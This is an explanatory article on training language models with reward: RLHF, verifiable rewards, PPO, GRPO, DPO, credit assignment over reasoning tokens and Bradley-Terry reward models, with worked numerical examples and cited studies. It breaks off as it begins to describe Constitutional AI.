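# Reinforcement learning from feedback in language models, and what it does to their intermediate reasoning

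## What does it mean to train a language model with reward?

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models. Reinforcement learning from feedback is a way of improving a model that can already write fluently. The model writes something, a grader gives it a number called the reward, and a training algorithm changes the model so that writing with a high reward becomes more likely. The grader can be a person, another model or a program that checks the writing.

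Most leading models now write out their reasoning before they answer, sometimes at great length. Reward therefore affects the reasoning as well as the answer, even though developers often score only the answer.

### From predicting text to answering questions

Language models read and write in tokens. A token is often a whole word, but rarer words are split into pieces. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Leiden is beautiful in summer.", which one common method splits into seven tokens: "Lei", "den", the four remaining words and the full stop.

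The model writes one token at a time, and each new token joins the text from which the model computes the next set of probabilities. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is therefore a product:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

In reinforcement learning, the policy, written π, is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. Here the policy is the language model being trained. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the three-token response has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. Any kind of training changes these probabilities by adjusting the model's parameters, which are numbers inside the model.

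The system usually produces a response by drawing each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. A setting called temperature controls how much these draws favor the most likely tokens. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, warns that a very low temperature can make the samples nearly alike, while a very high one can make many of them malformed. Both hinder learning by trial and error, which needs attempts that differ and that a grader can still read.

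A model first gets its probabilities from pretraining. Developers collect a huge body of text, often trillions of tokens, and train the model to predict each token from the ones before it. Nobody has to label the text, because the right answer at each position is the token that comes next. The resulting model continues documents well but is a poor assistant. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, which was given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and a description of the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model from the same family with further training, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

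That further training is called post-training, and it usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. People, or a stronger model, write good responses to a set of prompts, and the model trains on them with the same next-token objective as before, except that only the response tokens count toward the loss. The model learns to copy these responses, because the only token counted as correct at each position is the one in the example.

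Training a model to copy examples requires someone to write them first, and the objective cannot represent that one whole response is better than another, or that a tempting one is bad. Training with reward instead has the model write its own responses and scores them. The difference is roughly that between studying worked solutions and doing exercises with an answer key. As van Duijn and colleagues point out, recognizing a good output is typically easier than creating one.

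Wu (2025), in *Sailing AI by the Stars*, a survey of these methods, describes a change from passive learning on static data to active learning from feedback. The line between the two is less sharp than this suggests. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) had a model write 96 solutions to each problem, kept those with the right final answer, and ran ordinary supervised fine-tuning on them. The update was calculated just as it is when a model learns to copy text, but here the model had written the text itself and a score had selected it.

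### Sample, score, update, repeat

All the methods share one loop:

1. Sample one or more responses to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Have the grader give a reward to each response, or to parts of it.
3. Update the parameters so that what scored well becomes more probable and what scored badly becomes less so.
4. Go back to the first step with the changed policy.

The loop adjusts the policy to raise the expected reward, which is the average of r(x, y) over the prompts x and the responses y that the policy produces. Developers often subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the policy drifts from the starting model. The formula has no term for the designers' intentions, so if r is high for a response they would have disliked, the loop still makes that response more likely.

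Because each round of the loop draws new samples, the training data change with the policy and include its newest mistakes. Repetition is also worthwhile, since each pass over a problem yields new attempts. Lambert notes that supervised fine-tuning normally goes over its examples once or twice, whereas training on checkable problems can go over the same few problems hundreds or thousands of times. However, the loop can only strengthen behaviors that appear in the samples. Lambert describes the effect as taking behaviors that sometimes worked in the original model and making them robust.

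In the classic applications of reinforcement learning, an agent takes many actions in a row, such as the moves of a game, and may receive rewards along the way. In the usual setup for language models, Lambert explains, the prompt is the situation and the whole response is a single action, which receives one reward and ends the episode. Uesato and colleagues instead counted each step of a solution as an action. The designer chooses what counts as an action, and that choice determines whether the intermediate text can earn its own reward.

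### Three choices

Wu sorts the field along several dimensions. Three matter most for training: who or what gives the score, which part of the output is scored, and how the score is used to update the model.

People are the oldest source of scores for hard-to-define tasks, but they are too slow to grade every sample in a long training run. Developers therefore collect a limited number of human comparisons and train a reward model to predict which response people would prefer. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) if another AI model makes the comparisons. Some tasks don't require a judge of quality. Lambert contrasts explaining opportunity cost, which a grader has to assess for clarity and completeness, with finding the sum of all primes below 20, which a short program can check by extracting the final number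 and comparing it with 77. Such a program is called a verifier, and the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). For code, the verifier usually runs tests.

An outcome reward depends only on the final result, while a process reward is given for individual steps. Developers can update the model simply by training it to imitate its best samples. More often, they use a policy-gradient algorithm, which shifts the parameters in the direction that raises the expected reward. Two common ones are proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much each update changes the model, and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each response against others for the same prompt.

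| Method | Who or what scores | Part that usually gets the score | Usual update |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | A reward model that predicts people's preferences | The whole response | Policy gradient, typically PPO, with a KL penalty |
| RLAIF | A reward model that predicts another AI model's preferences | The whole response | As in RLHF |
| RLVR | A verifier that checks the answer or runs tests | The final answer, sometimes also the format | Policy gradient, often GRPO, often without a KL penalty |

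The names specify only who or what does the scoring. The other entries in each row describe common practice, and there are exceptions. Wu lists a version of RLHF that scores separate segments of a response, and the Tülu 3 team used PPO with verifiable rewards. Developers may also train one model with several of these methods in turn. Rewards are useful outside training too. For example, a system can sample many responses and show the user only the one with the highest score, which improves the output without changing the model.

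### One problem, four lines

Much of the research on rewarding steps uses school arithmetic, because the answers are easy to check and the working is easy to read. The standard collection is GSM8K, 8,500 word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. A problem of that type might run: a school buys 6 boxes of pencils with 24 pencils in each, and each of 14 new pupils takes 9 pencils. How many pencils remain? A model could write:

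1. 6 boxes × 24 pencils = 144 pencils.
2. 14 pupils × 9 pencils = 126 pencils.
3. 144 − 126 = 18 pencils remain.
4. Answer: 18.

Lines 1 to 3 are intermediate outputs. Together they form the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. Line 4 is the final answer. An outcome reward depends only on line 4. The verifier finds 18 there, matches it with the answer key and returns 1. A process reward assigns a number to every line, and here each line gets a 1.

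Outcome and process rewards can differ when the model reaches the right answer through wrong working. Suppose the model writes 6 × 24 = 134 and 14 × 9 = 116. The errors cancel, because 134 − 116 is also 18, so the outcome reward is still 1. A process reward marks lines 1 and 2 as errors. Line 3 correctly subtracts the wrong numbers, so its mark depends on the labeling rule. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find the first major mistake and counted everything from there on as incorrect, so line 3 would fail, as would the correct answer in line 4. If each step were judged by itself, line 3 could pass.

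Now suppose that lines 1 and 2 are right, but the model then writes 144 − 126 = 28. The outcome reward is 0 for the entire response, while a process reward still gives credit for the first two lines. Working out which parts of a response deserve credit or blame is called the credit assignment problem. It gets harder as responses get longer, and a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens and receive a single reward for all of them.

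Uesato and colleagues measured the two kinds of failure separately. Their final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. Their trace error is the share of correctly answered problems whose working contains at least one mistake. They measured trace error for safety reasons, because a simple check can filter out wrong answers but not faulty reasoning behind a right answer. They had no reliable program for checking steps, so human annotators reviewed 1,560 solutions and produced 9,856 labels for individual steps.

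Rewarding only the outcome also changes the reasoning. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so an update that makes the response more likely generally makes its reasoning more likely too, including any flawed steps. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, explains that in the RLVR recipe that made such training popular, only the answer and its format determine the reward. The models still began to backtrack and correct themselves in their reasoning.

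Intermediate outputs don't have to be arithmetic. In an example from Lambert, a reasoning model asked for a short poem about a goldfish collects images of bowls and sunlight, tries out verbs such as "dart" and "glide", and writes a reminder to avoid clichés, all before the first verse. A first draft of an essay is also an intermediate output, as is a web search that an AI agent runs while preparing a report. Most of these have no answer key, so it is much less clear than in arithmetic what a correct step would be.

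### From video games to reasoning models

Researchers had experimented with human scores for software agents before, but the modern line of work starts in 2017 with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, which covered Atari games and simulated robots. People compared pairs of video clips one to two seconds long, a reward model learned from their choices, and the agent trained on the reward model's scores. Feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions was enough, and about an hour of feedback taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, for which nobody had a ready formula. In 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, extended the approach to general instructions by combining supervised fine-tuning with RLHF. Their labelers preferred the output of the resulting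 model with 1.3 billion parameters to that of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. ChatGPT used nearly the same methods. The shift to checkable answers came in the fall of 2024, when Lambert and his co-authors coined the term RLVR and OpenAI released o1. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 had learned through large-scale reinforcement learning to use its chain of thought productively. DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025 with a published recipe. Nearly all leading models are now reasoning models. By July 2026 Raschka was calling them a standard part of new releases, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, released that month, let users choose among five or six levels of reasoning effort.

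## How does a score change what the model writes next?

After a grader scores a batch of responses, the training algorithm uses the scores to update the model's probabilities. The main algorithms do this in different ways, but they developed from one objective, which has an exact solution.

### The objective and its optimum

Training tries to find the policy π that maximizes

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

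The first term is the expected reward. In the second, π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two models, which for a prompt x is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) · log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

The sum runs over all possible responses y. It is zero when the two models agree exactly, and it grows as the policy moves probability onto responses the reference model rarely produces. The coefficient β controls how large the penalty is for this shift.

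Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the policy that maximizes this objective, a result they take from earlier work:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Each response's probability under the optimal policy π* is its starting probability times exp(reward/β), divided by Z(x), the sum of these products over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The proof starts from the objective, which for a single prompt is the average of r − β · log(π/π_ref) over the policy's responses. Solving the formula above for r and substituting it turns this average into β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). Only the KL divergence depends on π. It is never negative and equals zero when π = π*, so π* maximizes the objective.

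Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The starting model gives the first a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.1, and the grader gives them rewards of 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, the first answer's probability is multiplied by exp(0) = 1 and the second's by exp(2) ≈ 7.39. The products are 0.9 and 0.739, and dividing each by their sum, 1.639, gives the second answer a new probability of about 0.45. With β = 0.25, the second answer's multiplier is exp(4) ≈ 54.6, and its probability rises to about 0.86.

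At β = 0.5, raising the probability of the second answer to 0.86 would be too large a change. The expected reward would be 0.86, but subtracting the drift penalty of 0.79 would leave only 0.07, less than the untrained model's 0.10. The optimal probability is 0.45, which leaves about 0.25 after the penalty.

The formula multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor that depends on its reward, so a response that starts at zero stays at zero, and a very unlikely one needs a large factor to become common. Adding the same amount to every reward for a prompt changes nothing, because the extra factor cancels when the probabilities are renormalized. Two responses with equal rewards keep their relative odds. For example, if the starting model reaches the right answer by sound reasoning twice as often as by two errors that cancel, the optimal policy under an outcome reward keeps that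 two-to-one ratio.

The penalty matters more when the grader is a learned reward model than when it is a rule-based verifier. A learned reward model is accurate only for text like the text it was trained on, so a policy that drifts far enough may produce responses that the reward model scores too highly. Rafailov and colleagues give this as one reason for the penalty, and another is that it keeps the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring responses. The first reason mostly doesn't apply to a rule-based verifier. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore sets the penalty's weight, β, to zero, which also saves the memory and computation that the reference model would need.

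The second reason remains, though. With β at zero, any policy that always earns the top reward is optimal, however narrow its range of responses. *Euston* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained to stop agreeing with false mathematics, kept a coefficient of only 0.001. Its developers considered a separate test of the model's general abilities essential, because such a weak penalty leaves the policy free to change a lot.

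Nobody can compute π* directly for a real model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of just 100 tokens. Training therefore has to approach the optimum in small steps, using samples.

### The policy gradient

Each small step needs a direction. The gradient, written ∇, lists for every parameter how fast a quantity rises as that parameter increases. Leaving the KL penalty aside and writing π(y) for π(y | x), the gradient of the expected reward is

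∇J = ∇ Σ π(y) · r(y)
= Σ ∇π(y) · r(y)
= Σ π(y) · ∇log π(y) · r(y)
= E[r(y) · ∇log π(y)]

The third line uses the rule that ∇log π = ∇π / π. This makes the method practical because the last line is then an average over responses drawn from the policy. The system can estimate it by sampling some responses, calculating r · ∇log π for each, and taking the mean. Moving the parameters along ∇log π(y) makes response y more likely, and the reward scales that step.

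The derivation never takes the gradient of the reward, so the method works with any grader, even if nobody knows how a small change in the text would have changed the score. Since π(y) is a product of token probabilities, log π(y) is a sum with one term per token, so the update affects the probability of every token in the response. In *Lecture 3* of his course on post-training, Lambert presents REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, as the simplest algorithm built on this formula.

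Used as it stands, the formula is very noisy. Take the two answers again, and suppose that a single parameter controls the odds between them. At the starting probabilities, ∇log π is +0.9 for the second answer and −0.1 for the first. Now add 10 to both rewards, so that they are 10 and 11. The optimum is unchanged, but individual updates look strange:

- One time in ten, the model samples the second answer, and the update is 11 × 0.9 = +9.9.
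- Nine times in ten, it samples the first answer, and the update is 10 × (−0.1) = −1, which makes the worse answer more likely.

The average is 0.1 × 9.9 − 0.9 × 1 = +0.09, which is the correct gradient, but it would take many samples to estimate it accurately.

The remedy is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward for this prompt, from the reward. With the average reward, 10.1, as the baseline, the two updates become 0.9 × 0.9 = +0.81 and (−0.1) × (−0.1) = +0.01. Both now push in the right direction. Their average is still 0.09, but the standard deviation falls from about 3.3 to 0.24.

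Subtracting a baseline b from the score does not change the average gradient, as long as b does not depend on which response the model sampled. The subtracted part is E[b · ∇log π(y)] = b · Σ ∇π(y) = b · ∇ Σ π(y), which is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1 and the gradient of a constant is zero. The score minus the baseline estimates the advantage, or how much better the response did than expected. PPO and GRPO differ mainly in where they get the baseline.

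### PPO

A plain policy-gradient step uses each batch of samples once and then discards it. Generating responses takes a lot of compute, so taking several steps per batch would be more efficient, but after the first step the samples come from a slightly outdated policy. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, note that repeated steps on the same data often lead to "destructively large policy updates", and they propose PPO to address this problem.

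For each token, PPO calculates the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated the batch:

ρ = π(token) / π_old(token)

It then maximizes the average, over all tokens, of

min[ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A]

where A is the token's advantage and the clip function holds ρ within the stated range. A typical ε is 0.2. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.50 when the model wrote it. If its advantage is positive, the objective rises until the probability reaches 0.60 and then goes flat, so the token stops contributing to the update. If its advantage is negative, the flat part starts at 0.40. The limit works in one direction only. If updates for other tokens happen to drag a good token down to 0.30, its own gradient still pulls it back up at full strength.

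Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that 0 meant a random policy and 1 the best result. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best version that used a KL penalty instead averaged 0.74. With neither, the average was −0.39, because on one task the policy ended up far worse than random. The policies were tiny networks controlling virtual joints, so the exact numbers are weak evidence about language models, but the danger of reusing samples without a limit is the same.

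*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that clipping removes the incentive to move the policy further but puts no bound on the ratio or the KL divergence. Clipping compares the policy with a recent version of itself, which is updated with every batch, while the KL penalty compares it with a fixed model. Many small clipped steps can therefore still add up to a large drift.

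PPO gets its baseline from a value model, a second network trained alongside the policy. It reads the prompt and the response so far and predicts the reward still to come. In the pencil problem from the previous section, the value model might predict 0.8 after two correct multiplications. If the model then writes 144 − 126 = 28, the prediction might drop to 0.1, and the tokens of that line would get an advantage of about −0.7. In practice, PPO blends these one-step changes with longer-range estimates. One-step changes are less noisy than the actual final reward but, unlike it, are biased by the value model's errors. Lambert gives 0.95 as the usual setting for language models, on a scale from 0 (only one-step changes) to 1 (only the final reward).

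PPO takes up a lot of memory. Lambert counts four models in an RLHF run: the policy, the value model, the reference model and the reward model. The value model is typically about as large as the policy. It's also hard to train well, since it must estimate the value of every earlier position from a score that usually arrives only at the last token.

### GRPO

GRPO removes the value model. Researchers at DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 144,000 mathematics questions. For each question they sampled 64 responses and used the group's average reward as the baseline. The advantage of response i is

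A_i = (R_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

GRPO keeps PPO's ratio and clipping. Its original form also has a KL penalty, with β = 0.04 in the DeepSeek run. The rewards in that run came from a learned reward model, and GRPO became closely associated with verifiers later.

Suppose the model answers a question eight times, and a verifier marks two answers correct and six wrong. Each correct answer gets a reward of 1, and each wrong answer gets 0.

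- The mean is 2/8 = 0.25.
- The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433.
- Each correct response gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73.
- Each wrong response gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58.

The advantages always sum to zero. A correct response gets a larger advantage when fewer responses are correct. If only one of the eight were correct, its advantage would be +2.65. If six were correct, failures would be the rarer outcome, and each of the two would get −1.73.

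If all eight responses are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Apart from any KL penalty, such a group has no effect on the model, although it took as much compute to generate as any other. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, calculate how often this happens. If the model solves a problem with probability p, a group of G responses is all right or all wrong with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For groups of eight, that is under 1% when the model solves the problem half the time, but 66% when it solves it one time in twenty. Across Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured success rates, 44% of groups of eight would have only zero advantages.

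They also prove that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the first update on a prompt equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards times the average gradient of the correct responses minus that of the wrong ones. The standard deviation is 0.43 when two of eight responses are correct and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when half are. Hard problems need much larger groups for a reliable estimate. To get 95% of the update that an unlimited group would give, a problem that the model solves half the time needs 11 responses, and one that it solves 5% of the time needs 69.

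### Repairs to GRPO

*DAPO* (2025) addressed the wasted groups with dynamic sampling, which discards unanimous groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones. Unanimous groups become more common as training succeeds, because there are more prompts that the model solves on every attempt. But replacing them takes extra computation. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that getting at least one success and one failure takes an expected 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1 responses, where p is the success rate, or about 10 responses when p is 10%. *MR-IQA-2* (2026), which trained a model to rate image quality, tried both methods and went back to GRPO. Under GRPO, 15.75% of groups were unanimous. DAPO eliminated these and scored slightly better, but it needed 1.87 times as many samples and about 40% more training time per epoch.

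The original GRPO objective also has a length bias, because it averages over the tokens within each response before averaging over responses. A wrong response with an advantage of −0.58 gets a push of −0.0058 per token if it is 100 tokens long, but only −0.00058 if it is 1,000 tokens long. Long wrong answers are therefore penalized less per token, while among correct answers the bias favors short ones. Liu and colleagues argue that this bias may account for some of the growth in response length that others had read as a sign of deeper reasoning. Their version, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), removes the division by length. They found the same fault in several popular open-source implementations of PPO, even though PPO's published objective has no such division. Another fix is to average over all the tokens in the group at once, which most training libraries now do, according to *PrAg-PO*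 (2026). According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a sign of the bias is that responses keep getting longer while accuracy stays flat.

Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation, though it is less obvious that this needed fixing. Liu and colleagues object that the division gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always or almost never solves. By Bay and Yearick's formula, the multiplier for a group with one correct response in eight is 66% of the multiplier for an evenly split group under GRPO, and would be 44% without the division. The model therefore still learns most from evenly split groups under GRPO, but the division narrows the gap. In a simulated run with 6,000 artificial prompts, GRPO kept improving on the hardest prompts, where Dr. GRPO stalled. Whether the extra weight is a bias depends on what the developer wants, because training without the division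 raises average accuracy directly, while training with it puts more weight on the problems the model finds easiest and hardest.

GRPO can also be unstable. It calculates a separate probability ratio for each token, and over thousands of tokens a single extreme ratio can dominate an update. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) attributes the instability to these ratios and replaces them with one ratio for the whole response, the geometric mean of the token ratios. This made training notably steadier for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks.

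### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) goes back to the formula for the optimal policy and reads it in the other direction. If training turns a starting model and a reward into an optimal policy, then a starting model and an optimal policy reveal the reward. Rearranged, the formula says

r(x, y) = β · log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β · log Z(x)

Z(x) is still impossible to calculate, but it is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one response's reward from another's. In the two-answer example, with β = 0.5, the second answer's probability rose from 0.1 to 0.45 and the first's fell from 0.9 to 0.55. The difference in reward is therefore 0.5 × [log(0.45/0.1) − log(0.55/0.9)], which comes to 1 and matches the rewards in the example.

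Differences are all that preference data require. In the Bradley-Terry model, the standard way of fitting rewards to human comparisons, the probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Rafailov and colleagues substituted the expression above into that model and got a loss with no separate reward in it. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected one y_l, the loss is

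−log σ( β · log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β · log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss falls as the policy raises the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with the reference model as the starting line. Pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round get the most weight. When Rafailov and colleagues tried the method without this weighting, the model could degenerate.

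A developer can therefore train on a fixed set of comparisons, much as in supervised fine-tuning, without a reward model, a value model or sampling during training. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO at summarization and single-turn dialogue.

One drawback of DPO is that its loss depends only on relative probabilities. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that multiplying the probabilities of both responses by the same number leaves the loss unchanged. Training can therefore lower the probability of the preferred response, as long as that of the rejected one falls faster, and the lost probability goes to responses that nobody compared. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that DPO is also limited to preference data, whereas policy-gradient methods accept any reward, including a verifier's output.

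Finally, a fixed set of comparisons contains none of the mistakes that the policy develops during training. The DeepSeek researchers tested the value of fresh samples, meaning those from the current policy, with a simpler method: fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on its own correct answers. Answers sampled from the starting model worked about as well as fresh ones at first, but fresh ones were clearly better later, once the policy had changed more. The experiment didn't include DPO, but ordinary DPO also relies on samples from an earlier model, so it should have the same weakness.

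| Method | Models needed | What it saves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, value model, reference model, reward model | Fresh samples, since each batch serves for several updates | Memory and computation for a value model that is hard to train |
| GRPO | Policy and grader, plus a reference model if there is a KL penalty | The value model | Many responses per prompt, some of which teach nothing; one advantage for the whole response |
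| DPO | Policy and reference model | The reward model, the value model and all sampling during training | Works only with preference data, usually from an older policy |

Lambert thinks that in most RLHF work the quality of the data and the reward matters more than the algorithm, which mainly affects stability, efficiency and engineering effort. For reasoning, the choice of algorithm also determines how the credit for a single reward is spread over a long response.

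### One advantage for every token

REINFORCE and GRPO assign credit crudely, giving every token in a response the same signal regardless of what it contributed (*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a 2026 survey). PPO's value model can give different tokens different advantages.

In the pencil problem, the model might write "6 × 24 = 134", continue with "wait, that should be 144", and finish with the correct answer of 18. The verifier returns 1. If this is one of two correct responses in a group of eight, every token in it gets an advantage of +1.73, including the mistaken "134". The update therefore makes the model more likely to write 134 the next time it gets to that point. A response that did both multiplications correctly but got the subtraction wrong gets −0.58 on every token, so its correct lines become less likely.

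*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) describes a case in which a model wrote a database query where only the selected column was wrong. The training method combined several rewards into one advantage for the whole query. The other rewards outweighed the penalty for the error, so the wrong column got positive credit along with the rest of the query.

Training works anyway because the errors tend to average out. Suppose four of eight responses contain the slip and only one of those four recovers, while three of the four without the slip succeed. Half the group is correct, so each correct response gets an advantage of +1 and each incorrect one gets −1. The token "134" gets +1 once and −1 three times, a total of −2. The correct product, "144", gets +1 three times and −1 once at the same position, a total of +2. The slip becomes less likely, even though one response reinforced it. Averaged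 over many samples, these updates are exactly the policy gradient for the outcome reward. Giving every token in a response the same advantage adds noise to the gradient but does not bias it.

However, averaging removes only steps that lower the chance of a correct final answer. If the model repairs the slip so reliably that responses with it succeed as often as responses without it, the increases and decreases in the slip's probability cancel out, and training doesn't remove it. The same is true of a false statement that doesn't affect the answer. But the habit of checking and correcting becomes more likely whenever it fixes responses that would otherwise have failed.

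According to *OPPO* (2026), the ideal advantage of a token is the change it makes to the probability of eventual success. Suppose the model starts with a 25% chance of solving the pencil problem. Writing 134 lowers the chance to 10%, the correction raises it to 30%, and the remaining lines take it to 100%. The ideal advantages are then −0.15 for the slip, +0.20 for the correction and +0.70 for the rest. They add up to 0.75, which is the final reward of 1 minus the initial chance of success, so the total credit is fixed and only its division can vary.

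These probabilities are hard to estimate because a value model has to learn them from final rewards alone. VinePPO, a method described in the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), estimates them directly by sampling several continuations from a point in the response and counting how many succeed. This removes the value model but requires much more sampling. Eight continuations from each of 1,000 positions would add 8,000 continuations for a single response. More recently, in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, Manvi, Hong and Frans (2026) returned to using a value model and gave it privileged information in its prompt that the policy does not see. They report more accurate credit for individual tokens and faster learning. Another approach, process rewards, changes the reward itself as well as how it is distributed.

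Without such a refinement, an outcome reward under GRPO gives every token of a response the same advantage, including the tokens in a wrong step that the model later corrected. The reasoning is usually much longer than the answer, so most of the tokens whose probabilities the update raises or lowers are in text that no grader has scored.

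## How are human and AI judgments turned into a reward?

When no program can check a response, such as a summary or medical advice, the reward has to come from the judgments of people or other models.

### Why people compare

Most projects collect judgments by asking which of two responses is better, rather than asking for marks out of ten. Christiano and colleagues found that people were much more consistent when comparing than when giving absolute scores. Comparisons avoid disagreements about the scale, such as one rater giving a 7 where another would give a 5. The researchers also tested how much information comparisons lose, using a simulated rater that knew the true reward. On robot tasks, a reward model trained on the simulated rater's comparisons worked much better than one trained on the exact reward totals, probably because the totals varied so much in size. On Atari games, neither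 was consistently better.

Raters often compare two responses, A and B, on a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", or on an eight-point scale that rules out ties. According to Lambert's *Preference Data*, developers commonly reduce these ratings to a choice of A or B before training. The choice is relative, so both responses may be wrong and the chosen one may only be less wrong.

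### The Bradley-Terry model

To turn comparisons into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which appeared above in the derivation of DPO. It gives each response a score r and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

A difference of 0 means a 50% chance that the rater picks A. A difference of 1 means about 73%, 2 about 88% and 3 about 95%. In the same way, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

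The reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer, which outputs one number instead of token probabilities. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected one y_l, its loss is

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the preferred response 1 point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point lower. In the second case, the update that raises the preferred response's score relative to the other is nearly three times as strong. When raters disagree, their judgments push the gap between the scores in opposite directions, and the loss is lowest where these pushes balance. If 73 of 100 raters prefer response A, this happens when A scores about 1 point higher.

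The gap therefore measures how lopsided the vote was, not how much better A is. A small flaw that every rater notices produces a larger gap than a serious error that only a few catch. Single scores also can't represent circular preferences, where most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Only differences between scores matter, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set it so that responses written by their labelers averaged 0.

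Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%. People make mistakes at a fairly constant rate, even when one option is obviously better, and without this assumption a single mistake on an easy pair would have a large effect on the scores.

### From robots to InstructGPT

The 2017 experiments covered eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, and the agent never saw the true reward. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task before comparing pairs of clips, taking three to five seconds per pair. Robots trained on 700 comparisons did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward.

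The games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the agent learned a good deal in most of them but never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, training on human feedback worked better than training on the game's own score. An agent that drives at random rarely passes another car, so it rarely scores, but the raters gave credit for getting closer to passing one.

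Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the rallies went on forever. The reward model had learned only from the clumsy play of an untrained agent, so its rewards for other kinds of play were unreliable.

To train InstructGPT in 2022, Ouyang and colleagues used a screening test to select about 40 contractors, who wrote example responses and ranked outputs. For each of the 33,000 prompts in the reward model's training set, a labeler ranked four to nine responses. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. When they shuffled the pairs as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they processed all the pairs from a prompt together.

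Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to those of GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. On tasks that should use only the information provided, such as summarizing, it made things up in 21% of responses, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Scores on several public benchmarks fell, but mixing some pretraining text into the updates reversed much of the decline.

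The labelers, who had been screened and trained, agreed with one another about which response was better on 72.6% of comparisons, compared with 50% expected by chance. A second group, who had produced no training data, agreed on 77.3%. Reward models predicted the choices of the labelers they had learned from 72.4% of the time and those of other labelers 69.6% of the time, about as well as one labeler predicts another. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the model learned the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors, and not "human values" in general. Labelers' judgments also depended on their instructions, which put helpfulness first for training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first for the final evaluation.

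### Replacing the rater with a model

Human comparisons are also expensive. Lambert puts the price of a small contract at about $500,000, with the data arriving over roughly six weeks. Anthropic showed in 2022 that a model could supply many of the comparisons. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote 16 short principles about harmful behavior and used them to train a model in two stages.

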